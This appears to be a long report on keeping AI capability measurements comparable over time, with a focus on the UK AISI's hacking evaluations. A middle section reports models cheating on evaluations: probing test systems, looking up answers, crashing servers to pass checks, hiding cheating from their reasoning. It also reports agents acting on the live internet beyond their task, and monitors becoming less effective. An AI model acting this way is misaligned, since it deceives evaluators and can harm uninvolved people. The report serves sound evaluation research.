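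Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours on an old set of tasks and three hours on a new set. The linking factor is 2/3. If next year's model has a horizon of six hours on the new tasks, its linked value is four hours, and the series shows one doubling. Comparing six hours directly with two would show a tripling, but the extra growth would come entirely from the change of tasks.

Multiplying works for hours because zero hours means the same thing on both sets of tasks. PISA's and CAISI's points have no natural zero, so the equivalent correction adds or subtracts a constant. Both corrections assume that the new test changes every result in the same way. If the new tasks lengthen one model's horizon by half and triple another's, no single factor corrects both.

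PISA tests 15-year-olds, so it can't give the old and new tests to the same pupils three years apart. Instead, it repeats some questions from earlier rounds. For the 2022 round, the OECD kept the difficulty of each repeated question fixed at its value from the previous round, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report*. When pupils in the new round do better on those questions, the estimate of their ability rises. Statisticians then use pupils' estimated ability and their answers to the new questions to work out how hard those questions are, which places them on the old scale.

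This works only if there are enough common questions and they keep measuring the same thing. The OECD requires both for comparing rounds, along with adequate coverage of the subject by the common questions. TIMSS and PIRLS, two other international school studies, reuse 60% of their questions in the next round. In TIMSS, this gave the 2007 and 2011 rounds 126 common questions for eighth-grade mathematics, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*.

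The OECD also checks whether old questions still fit the scale. If a question no longer fits in one country or language, the statisticians estimate a separate difficulty for it there or, in rare cases, drop it. In 2022 they checked whether the new mathematics questions measured a different skill from the old ones by treating the two sets as tests of separate abilities. The average results of different country and language groups on the two sets had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, and the OECD kept a single scale. An AI measuring body could run the same check whenever it adds tasks.

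Bodies that test AI have a large advantage over school testers because a stored model does not change over time as students do. A body can give the same model both versions of a test, even years apart, if it still has access. But it has to be exactly the same model. In spring 2026, AISI tested two successive checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was clearly better at hacking, although both had the same name.

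### The uncertainty that linking adds

A different choice of common questions would have given a slightly different link. PISA's statisticians therefore include linking error when they compare rounds, alongside the errors from testing only a sample of pupils and from giving each of them a limited number of questions. If SE1 and SE2 are the standard errors of the two rounds' results, the standard error of the change is:

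SE of change = √(SE1² + SE2² + link²)

Scotland's average reading score fell from 493 in 2022 to 488 in 2025, which the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* describes as broadly stable. A five-point fall might not be statistically significant. For example, if each average has a standard error of 3 points and the linking error is 2, the standard error of the change is √(9 + 9 + 4), or about 4.7. A change has to be nearly twice its standard error, here about 9 points, before statisticians usually call it significant.

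Linking error matters even more for large averages. When scores are averaged over 35 countries, the sampling error is small, perhaps half a point in each round. With the same linking error of 2, the standard error of the change would be about 2.1, nearly all of it from the link. Testing another million pupils would hardly reduce it. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, a fall that would be statistically significant unless the linking error were above 4.5 points. For the 14-point fall in reading, the linking error would have to be above 7 points to remove significance.

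The OECD estimates the linking error by scaling the same pupils' answers twice. One calculation uses the question difficulties as the statisticians first estimated them, and the other uses difficulties they re-estimated with data from later rounds. Each country then has two averages for the same pupils, and the spread of the differences gives the linking error:

link² = (1/G) × Σ(first average − second average)²

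Here G is the number of countries, and the sum runs over all of them. In practice the OECD uses a version that stops a few unusual countries from dominating the result.

The formula misses any error that raises or lowers every country's score by the same amount, because the statisticians first align the two scales so that the differences average out to zero across countries. A change of booklets like NAEP's could cause such an error, and so could an AI measuring body that gave every model better tools without telling anyone.

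In 2015, PISA moved most testing to computers, adopted a more flexible scaling model, and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. The OECD widened the uncertainty around comparisons instead of recalculating past results with the new methods. This leaves published figures unchanged, but it limits how small a change PISA can detect. An institution that measures AI can recalculate past results more easily, because it can test old models again.

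### AISI's hacking series

AISI's tests of hacking skill are the best example so far of a public body trying to keep its AI results comparable over time. Its "narrow cyber suite" is a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the others would take. Like METR, it calculates each model's time horizon from how often the model succeeds on tasks of different lengths.

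Each model also has a token budget, a cap on how much text it may read and produce per task. AISI set this at 2.5 million tokens and gave the models only simple software for doing the tasks, to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* interprets one result as meaning that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with this budget, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the suite.

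AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave the first published figure, roughly eight months, and called it an upper bound. AISI's February 2026 estimate, published in May, was 4.7 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

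Some of the apparent 70% speed-up in hacking progress over one winter comes from differences in measurement. The eight-month figure described growth since early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure began in late 2024, when companies started releasing models that reason at length before answering. The eight-month figure also relied entirely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take.

A separate study shows how much the starting date can matter. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals and used METR's method to measure AI hacking skill. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both figures come from the same study, so the tasks and method were the same. This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024.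 It also means that a body can nearly halve its reported doubling time by quietly moving the starting date, without testing anything new.

The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust in other ways. AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also analysed METR's results on software tasks and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if AISI and METR used different methods.

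The trouble is at the top of the scale, where only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human timings for those six. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon that long. Suppose a model could solve only 80% of all the eight-hour hacking tasks that AISI might have written. There would still be about a 26% chance that it could solve all six tasks in a random selection (0.8^6). Repeating the same six tasks doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the model can solve others. AISI therefore showed very wide upper error margins for both models. Both were well above the earlier trend, but in May AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or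 the start of a faster trend.

The cap also kept the suite usable by making the models fail more often. AISI reported that without it, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to tell them apart. With the cap, some failures came from models reaching the limit, like students running out of time in an exam.

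### How much the token budget matters

The 2.5 million token cap probably did little harm when models were weaker. They got lost or stuck early in a long task, and a larger budget mostly prolonged this. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, found that this changed around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

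AISI had followed NAEP's rule and kept its measure the same, but the meaning of the measure changed anyway, because a cap that once had little effect on the best models' results had begun to leave much of their ability unmeasured.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, examined this more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, they gave three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI the same software, prompts and budgets on five tests. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the researchers told it whether its answers were right in only half of the attempts. They also reused AISI's data from two hacking tests.

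A larger token budget helped much more in some subjects than in others. On FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, an even larger increase added almost nothing. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails.

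The gains also varied between models, which is a more serious problem for a series of results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models could solve harder tasks, and on nearly every test they solved them more reliably. They needed fewer tokens on four of the six tests but showed no clear reduction on the other two.

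AISI then recalculated its hacking series at different token budgets in *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026. For models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. By late October, AISI had not posted a newer estimate on its blog.

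| Estimate | Models since | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Early 2023 | 50% | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026, 2.5 million tokens | Mid-2025 | 80% | 2.2 to 3.0 months |
| AISI, summer 2026, 50 million tokens | Mid-2025 | 80% | 1.3 to 1.6 months |
| Lyptus, 2 million tokens | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
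| METR's software tasks, AISI's calculation | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

All of these figures could be right, because each measures something slightly different. Much of the difference between "eight months" and "six weeks" comes from the starting date and the budget, but a minister who heard the first figure in December and the second in July would reasonably think that something dramatic had happened in between.

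### An unannounced change of budget

If a body changed its token budget without disclosing it, readers could mistake the effect for months of AI progress. In AISI's figures, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That sevenfold increase equals about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would look like 13 months of progress that had not taken place. At the faster pace of 67 to 91 days per doubling, it would look like six to eight months.

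The 14-hour horizon calls for some caution because the suite's longest task in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate comes from extending the curve beyond the data. AISI also used a penalised fit for the summer estimates, which restrains extreme results, so it is safest to compare them with each other and not with those from May.

Models gain different amounts from a larger budget, so a body cannot reliably convert results between the two budgets by running one model at both. If that model's horizon grew sevenfold, dividing all later results by seven would be wrong for any model that gained more or less. AISI found one recent model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six.

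The gap is likely to be wider for older models. Suppose a much older model goes from 10 minutes to 20 when it gets the larger budget. A body that used this model as its overlap would halve all its new results, reporting the best model's 14 hours as 7 when the old method would have given 2. That error is worth another 1.8 doublings. If the body used the newest model as the overlap instead, it would divide the old model's 20 minutes by seven and get under 3 minutes instead of 10. This would make past models look weaker than they were, and progress since then look faster.

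Averaging the factors over several models would not solve the problem, because the right factor keeps changing as models improve. If the trend is 60% steeper at the larger budget, the large-budget horizon doubles 1.6 times each time the small-budget horizon doubles, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. At the recent pace, a linking factor that was correct in January would be off by about 50% by the end of March.

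Allowing for linking error does not make the results comparable either. Linking error covers random differences in how the overlap models respond, but here the differences follow release dates, and change across release dates is what the series is meant to track. NAEP's panel suggested a similar problem in 1988, that the new test design had hurt some students more than others.

### What a measuring body can do

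An institution could run two series of tests. One would use the same tasks, budget and software every time, as AISI's 2.5 million series does, to show how fast models were improving under fixed conditions. The other would use whatever budget and tools got the best performance from each model. NAEP eventually adopted a similar arrangement, with a long-term trend test that changes little and a main test that it updates more freely.

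Each series would mislead on its own. A security minister who saw only the frozen series would think the best models could handle two-hour hacking tasks, when an attacker willing to pay for 20 times as many tokens might manage 14-hour ones. The frozen series also cannot show further improvement once models complete all the longest tasks within the cap, as Mythos Preview did. The best-effort series is closer to what an attacker could do, but it rises partly because testers get better at elicitation, so its slope is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress.

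The most reliable way to change a method is to re-run old models under the new one. A body that moves to a larger token budget, for example, can retest last year's models and publish a corrected history, with no need for a linking factor. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens. Its hacking data in McFadyen and colleagues' study covered 71 tasks with five attempts at each, so at that rate a re-run would cost roughly $3,600 per model, or about $43,000 for a dozen. The newest models may cost a good deal more per token, and staff time is extra, but a government can probably afford this for a figure it uses to plan its defences.

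Access to old models is the harder part, because companies withdraw them and a measuring body can then re-run them only if the company agrees. Models that anyone can download are more dependable, because the body can keep its own copy. It would be sensible to include several in every round, even when they are well behind the frontier, though testing them cannot show how the best closed models respond to a larger budget.

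AISI and McFadyen et al. favour solving this by publishing a curve that shows how performance changes with the token budget. One long attempt provides the results for every shorter one, so testers don't need a separate run for each budget. They record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. A success after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million and as a success at any budget above 8 million. AISI made its summer estimates from records like these, and a body that always tests at 50 million tokens can use the same data to continue its old 2.5 million series.

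Results from long runs are comparable with the original series below 2.5 million tokens only if two conditions hold. First, information about the larger budget mustn't change the model's behaviour, for example by making it work more slowly. Second, the software must stay the same. AISI's long runs use a tool that summarises a model's earlier work when its memory fills up. If the original series ran without that tool, the two sets of results may differ even below 2.5 million tokens. A body could check this by running a few models with and without the tool.

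Curves also show when a test has stopped too early. If a model's success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound, and the body should report it as one. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models in McFadyen and colleagues' study were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI is now trying to identify the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. The body would still need a headline number, because few ministers will study a curve, so it has to choose one point on the curve and keep using it.

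Tokens may not be the best thing to hold constant. Their price tends to fall, so an attacker with $100 can buy a longer attempt each year. A series at a fixed dollar cost would therefore rise faster than one at a fixed number of tokens. It might be more relevant to a security ministry, but it would mix improvements in the models with cuts in their price. A body that has curves of performance against tokens and a record of prices could calculate both series.

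Test conditions other than the token budget can also change. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised results on all five of their main tests by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it was not. A body that froze its token budget but began allowing second attempts would repeat NAEP's mistake. Bodies that rely on expert judgement can make the same mistake. If the OECD switches between its two published rules for awarding a level, it will need some of the same experts to rate the same AI systems under both rules, which is harder if it also rotates its panels.

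It seems best to test at a large budget, publish the curve of scores against budget, and use the score at one fixed budget as the long-term series. When the method has to change, the body should run the old and new versions side by side for at least two rounds, in line with NAEP's advice on new questions, and re-run as many old models as it can. One round can show how far apart the two methods' results are, but a second is needed to show whether the gap is growing.

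Sometimes a body will lose the overlap between rounds anyway, perhaps because a company has withdrawn the old models or because the best models now complete every task. It should then announce a break in the series and start again. NAEP released its 1986 reading results in 1988 without comparing them with earlier years.

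## Replacing worn-out tests and running them securely

By the summer of 2026, AISI's estimates of models' time horizons for hacking were doubling every 1.3 to 3 months, depending on the token budget. At that pace, by the time a test that takes five months to build is ready, models' horizons will be three to fourteen times as long as when the work began. A measuring body therefore needs a steady supply of new tests and must keep them from leaking.

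### The life of a test

Designers start by deciding which skill matters. AISI first tested hacking with adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI went on to build its own practice networks, or cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that real attackers have to get past.

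Skilled people should then attempt the test before any model does. Their results provide a human baseline, such as the expert hours on which AISI bases its time horizons, and their complaints show which tasks are broken. This is slow and expensive, because few experts can attempt a hard hacking task, and those who do must keep it secret. The baseline also becomes less useful once models outperform the experts. AISI wrote in its first trends report that models were rapidly surpassing expert baselines.

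A test in use can leak into training data if someone posts a solution online or a company keeps the questions that testers sent to its model. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can find copies and remove them from their training data, but this works only if developers search for the string.

Even if a test never leaks, models eventually saturate it. No model completed "The Last Ones", an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of its ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

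Public tests are no more durable. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The older flaws and their solutions may have been in its training data, or the recent flaws may be harder. A tester could investigate by running a model whose training ended before any of these flaws became public. If that model also did much better on the older flaws, having seen them in training could not be the reason.

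A saturated test can still measure weaker models, including the downloadable ones that interest security ministries, and it can provide the overlap needed to link old results to new ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI meant its next hard test, Zero Energy, to last. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include automated protection against malicious software, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

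The designers of AISI's earlier ranges left a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has no such path. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI gave the models only this goal. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

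| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between one model and the next. The range can still distinguish the two models that solved it, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half the time and money that the other did. The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long, and the median is the safer figure for a measuring body to emphasise.

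*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. No people or AI systems responded to attacks on the range. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy also lacks the cloud services, older equipment and careless users that most real organisations have.

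The range also had an error in its router settings, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems first, but the error let them reach protected systems without doing so. Real networks contain mistakes too, and exploiting them is a large part of hacking. The models still had to defeat the hardened systems inside, but the result shows little about whether they could have got past the outer defences.

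The lack of defenders probably matters more, because a security team would have a good deal of time to notice an intruder who was active for 15 hours. On the other hand, AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it is reliable on this network, but we cannot tell from one network how often it would succeed on others.

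The NCSC still had enough evidence to tell organisations to reassess their defences. AISI now has to start on another range. If ranges take five months to build and may last only one round, a measuring body needs to build several at once. Giving each range intermediate goals, like the 32 steps of The Last Ones, would also help testers see models getting closer before one succeeds.

### SWE-bench Verified

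A measuring body could avoid this work by using public tests, but SWE-bench Verified shows the risks. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models. CAISI used it too. The test has 500 programming problems, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automated checks determine whether it works.

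OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress. It audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected working fixes.

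That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that wrote a working fix every time might therefore score only about 84%, unless some of its fixes passed the faulty checks anyway. Models were already scoring close to this limit, so the slow progress was at least partly due to the faulty problems.

OpenAI also objected that models had learned from the answers, which were on the public internet along with the problems. Leaked answers raise scores while faulty checks lower them, so nobody can tell from a score alone how good a model is. A measuring body could have repaired the checks but not undone the leak.

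SWE-bench Verified was also OpenAI's own product. OpenAI selected the problems, sold models that were tested on them, decided when the test had stopped working and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had good reasons to drop the test, but a government series built on it would have lost its credibility because of a company's announcement, on a date the company chose.

### Secret questions

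PISA and NAEP keep many of their questions secret and reuse them in later rounds. Teachers cannot prepare pupils for these questions, which helps keep scores comparable over time. Both programmes publish a selection of their other questions so that teachers, parents and critics can judge whether the test is sensible, then replace the published questions with new ones.

PISA's practice of publishing some of its questions is harder to copy for AI. A pupil who has taken PISA remembers a few questions at most, but an AI company's servers can record every question exactly. A developer can also use a few published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. An AI measuring body would be safer publishing a smaller share, and only questions it no longer needs.

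NIST keeps the test data to itself in its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that Kelley reported on in July 2026. The programme covers only selected areas. Developers cannot train on unreleased data, so it avoids the main problem with SWE-bench Verified. NIST already tests face recognition this way. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see.

Frontier models usually stay on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the questions there. A developer may therefore receive unpublished questions on the first day of testing. The measuring body needs either a binding promise that the developer will not keep the questions or a way to run the model on computers the developer cannot monitor. Without one of these, it should assume that each question becomes less secret every time it is used.

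A public testing body can check whether a company has trained on its test questions by holding some back. Suppose the company's new model gets 80% on questions that testers have already sent to the company's servers, but 60% on equally hard questions that the body has never shared. The company has probably trained on the old questions, deliberately or not. Classified tests, which some governments use, are better protected, but the public is even less able to judge their results.

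### Models that cheat

Keeping a test secret does not stop a model from finding a way around the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer.

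AISI ran each model 475 times. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports attempted cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be. More capable models did not cheat more, and AISI suspects that the rate depends largely on how a company trains its models.

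These were attempts, and AISI says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating affected its published results. Hamin and Edelman did find successful cheating when they searched CAISI's old transcripts, the full records of what models did during a test. They published their findings in November 2025. Some models had found the answers, for example by downloading a newer version of a program in which the fault was already fixed. Others had passed the automatic marking without doing the task, for example by crashing the server in a CAISI test that asked them to exploit a particular flaw.

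*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, reports much more cheating. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 public hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench hacking puzzles | Runs solved by cheating | At least 0.3% |
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Runs solved by cheating | At least 0.1% by finding answers and 0.2% by fooling the marking |
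| CAISI, its own exploit test | Runs solved by cheating | At least 4.8% |
| AISI, hacking tasks | Runs with attempted cheating | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis, public hacking tasks | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |

With ordinary instructions, the models Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of their attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. About 15% of all runs were therefore successful cheats, compared with the 0.3% CAISI found on Cybench. Kouremetis tested newer models, and CAISI describes its own figures as lower bounds, but it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. If cheating had been impossible, the models would probably have passed between 26.1% and 41.5% of attempts, since a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. To find out, a tester has to close the loophole and run the task again.

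Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, instructions against cheating sometimes increased it. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems, which is more dangerous for whoever runs the test.

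Someone therefore has to check the transcripts. Asking models whether they cheated is not enough, because the models AISI tested did not always admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Nor is it enough to read the reasoning they write as they work, because they often cheated without mentioning it there.

People cannot read every transcript in full. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of this was probably the model rereading its own earlier work, but if a tenth was new text, one person would need about nine weeks of full-time reading to read it. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious behaviour and also has people review transcripts. It has released tools for this work that other institutes can use, including Inspect Scout and Transect.

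Automated monitors miss some cheating, and catching it may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), however, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. Even rare cheating can still distort a result. AISI's longest time horizons depended on six tasks, so one undetected shortcut among them would matter more than dozens on easy puzzles.

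A measuring body should budget for this checking in every test and allow time for it when setting publication dates. AISI notes that the extra work delays reliable results and, in the worst case, can invalidate them. Cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### AISI's testing incident and pause

Cheating can also become a security problem. In one AISI evaluation, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage.

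A more serious incident followed in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

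AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see what an attacker could do with them. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that no real-world harm was thought to have resulted. According to Muncaster, AISI identified several causes. Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and the monitoring was not designed to track runs in real time. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more unusual methods.

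Both incidents involved tasks that models could barely solve, if at all. This is a problem for test designers, because a test must be too hard for today's models to remain useful for long. It seems wise to treat the hardest new tasks as the most dangerous to run, and to have people confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. By then, with the NCSC's help, the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and reassessed how it designed its evaluations and their environments.

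The pause lasted about eight weeks, and at the recent pace the best models' time horizons could have grown by 60% to 190% in that time. GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause. AISI later tested it on Zero Energy and added it to the series, but officials had to wait until December for the result. In the meantime, Irregular, the testing company that had earlier worked with AISI, published its own assessment, which gave officials some information but used a different scale.

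A pause can damage a regular series in two other ways. If a company withdraws a model before testing resumes, the gap may be permanent. The new security rules may also change the test. A model that could once look things up online may do worse without internet access, even though its skills are the same. The body would then need to link the two sets of results or announce a break in the series. It would help to run the tasks used to track the long-term trend entirely offline from the start, so that the body could continue them while it fixed the riskier tests.

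### Checking a secret test from outside

The more a measuring body keeps secret, the more its readers have to take on trust. One remedy is to let a few outsiders see everything. These reviewers would have security clearance but no job at the body or at an AI company. They could read the questions, inspect the marking and choose transcripts at random to check. If they checked 60 randomly chosen successes and found no cheating, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all successes involved cheating, provided they could recognise it.

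Reviewers should examine the finished test as well as the plans. The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security design, but the finished range still had the router mistake. The NCSC is also part of the British government, so its approval will not reassure everyone abroad.

A second institute can provide a stronger check by testing the same model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, and included ExploitBench scores with 95% confidence intervals.

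Two governments backed this finding, so it is harder to dismiss as one institute's error. But a joint report is weaker evidence than two separate ones, because institutes that plan the work together can make the same mistake. They would learn more by testing the model separately and exchanging results only when both had finished. If one institute measured a success rate of 60% and the other 45%, the gap would show how much the result depends on the tester, which neither institute's margin of error would reveal.

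Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but AISI then found that it broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular's targets may have been tougher, or AISI may have given the model more time. The model also scored only 52% on evading detection in Irregular's test, a weakness that matters less on a range where nobody responds to attacks. Both tests are private, so outsiders can't determine why the results differ, but a reviewer cleared to see both probably could.

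Institutes have more possible partners than they used to. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first shared guidance on good practice in July. Shared methods make it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests. They also make it more likely that everyone will overlook the same problem, so at least one institute should build its own test of the same skill.

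The public can check a secret test only after the measuring body has stopped using it. Once a new test had replaced the old one, the body could publish the retired tasks with the marking rules and a selection of transcripts. To prove that it had not changed the tasks, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the files before first using them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Anyone could later recalculate the code from the released files and compare it with the published one.

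The Last Ones would be a good candidate for release, since several models have now solved it and it simulates a weakly defended network. The body would have to withhold any tasks it still needed as an overlap. Some questions about chemical or biological weapons will never be safe to publish, so the public will have to rely on the cleared reviewers for those.

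## Getting access to the models

Even a measuring body with an excellent test may have no model to run it on, because most frontier models stay on their developers' servers. Each developer decides who may use a model, which version they may use and for how long. An evaluator's access can range from an ordinary paid account to working in the developer's offices.

### The access ladder

It helps to think of access as a ladder. The table starts at the bottom rung.

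| Rung | What the tester gets | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model that customers use, after release | What ordinary users can do |
| Pre-deployment access | A model the company has not yet released | Capability, early enough for officials to prepare |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses few dangerous requests | Full skill at hacking, biology or chemistry |
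| Reasoning traces | The unedited text a model writes as it works | Some cheating, and signs that the model recognised a test |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | Ability after further training, and the same model again years later |
| Internal documents | Test results and records of use, often with staff interviews | Unreleased models, and what AI does inside the company |

Testers can run most benchmarks through the public interface, but if they wait for it, attackers get the model on the same day. Access before release solves that problem, but not every problem with access. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which lets other programs use a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model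 to be roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence that Anthropic shared. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the company. Even with early access, METR's answer to the question governments care about most depended partly on what Anthropic chose to tell it.

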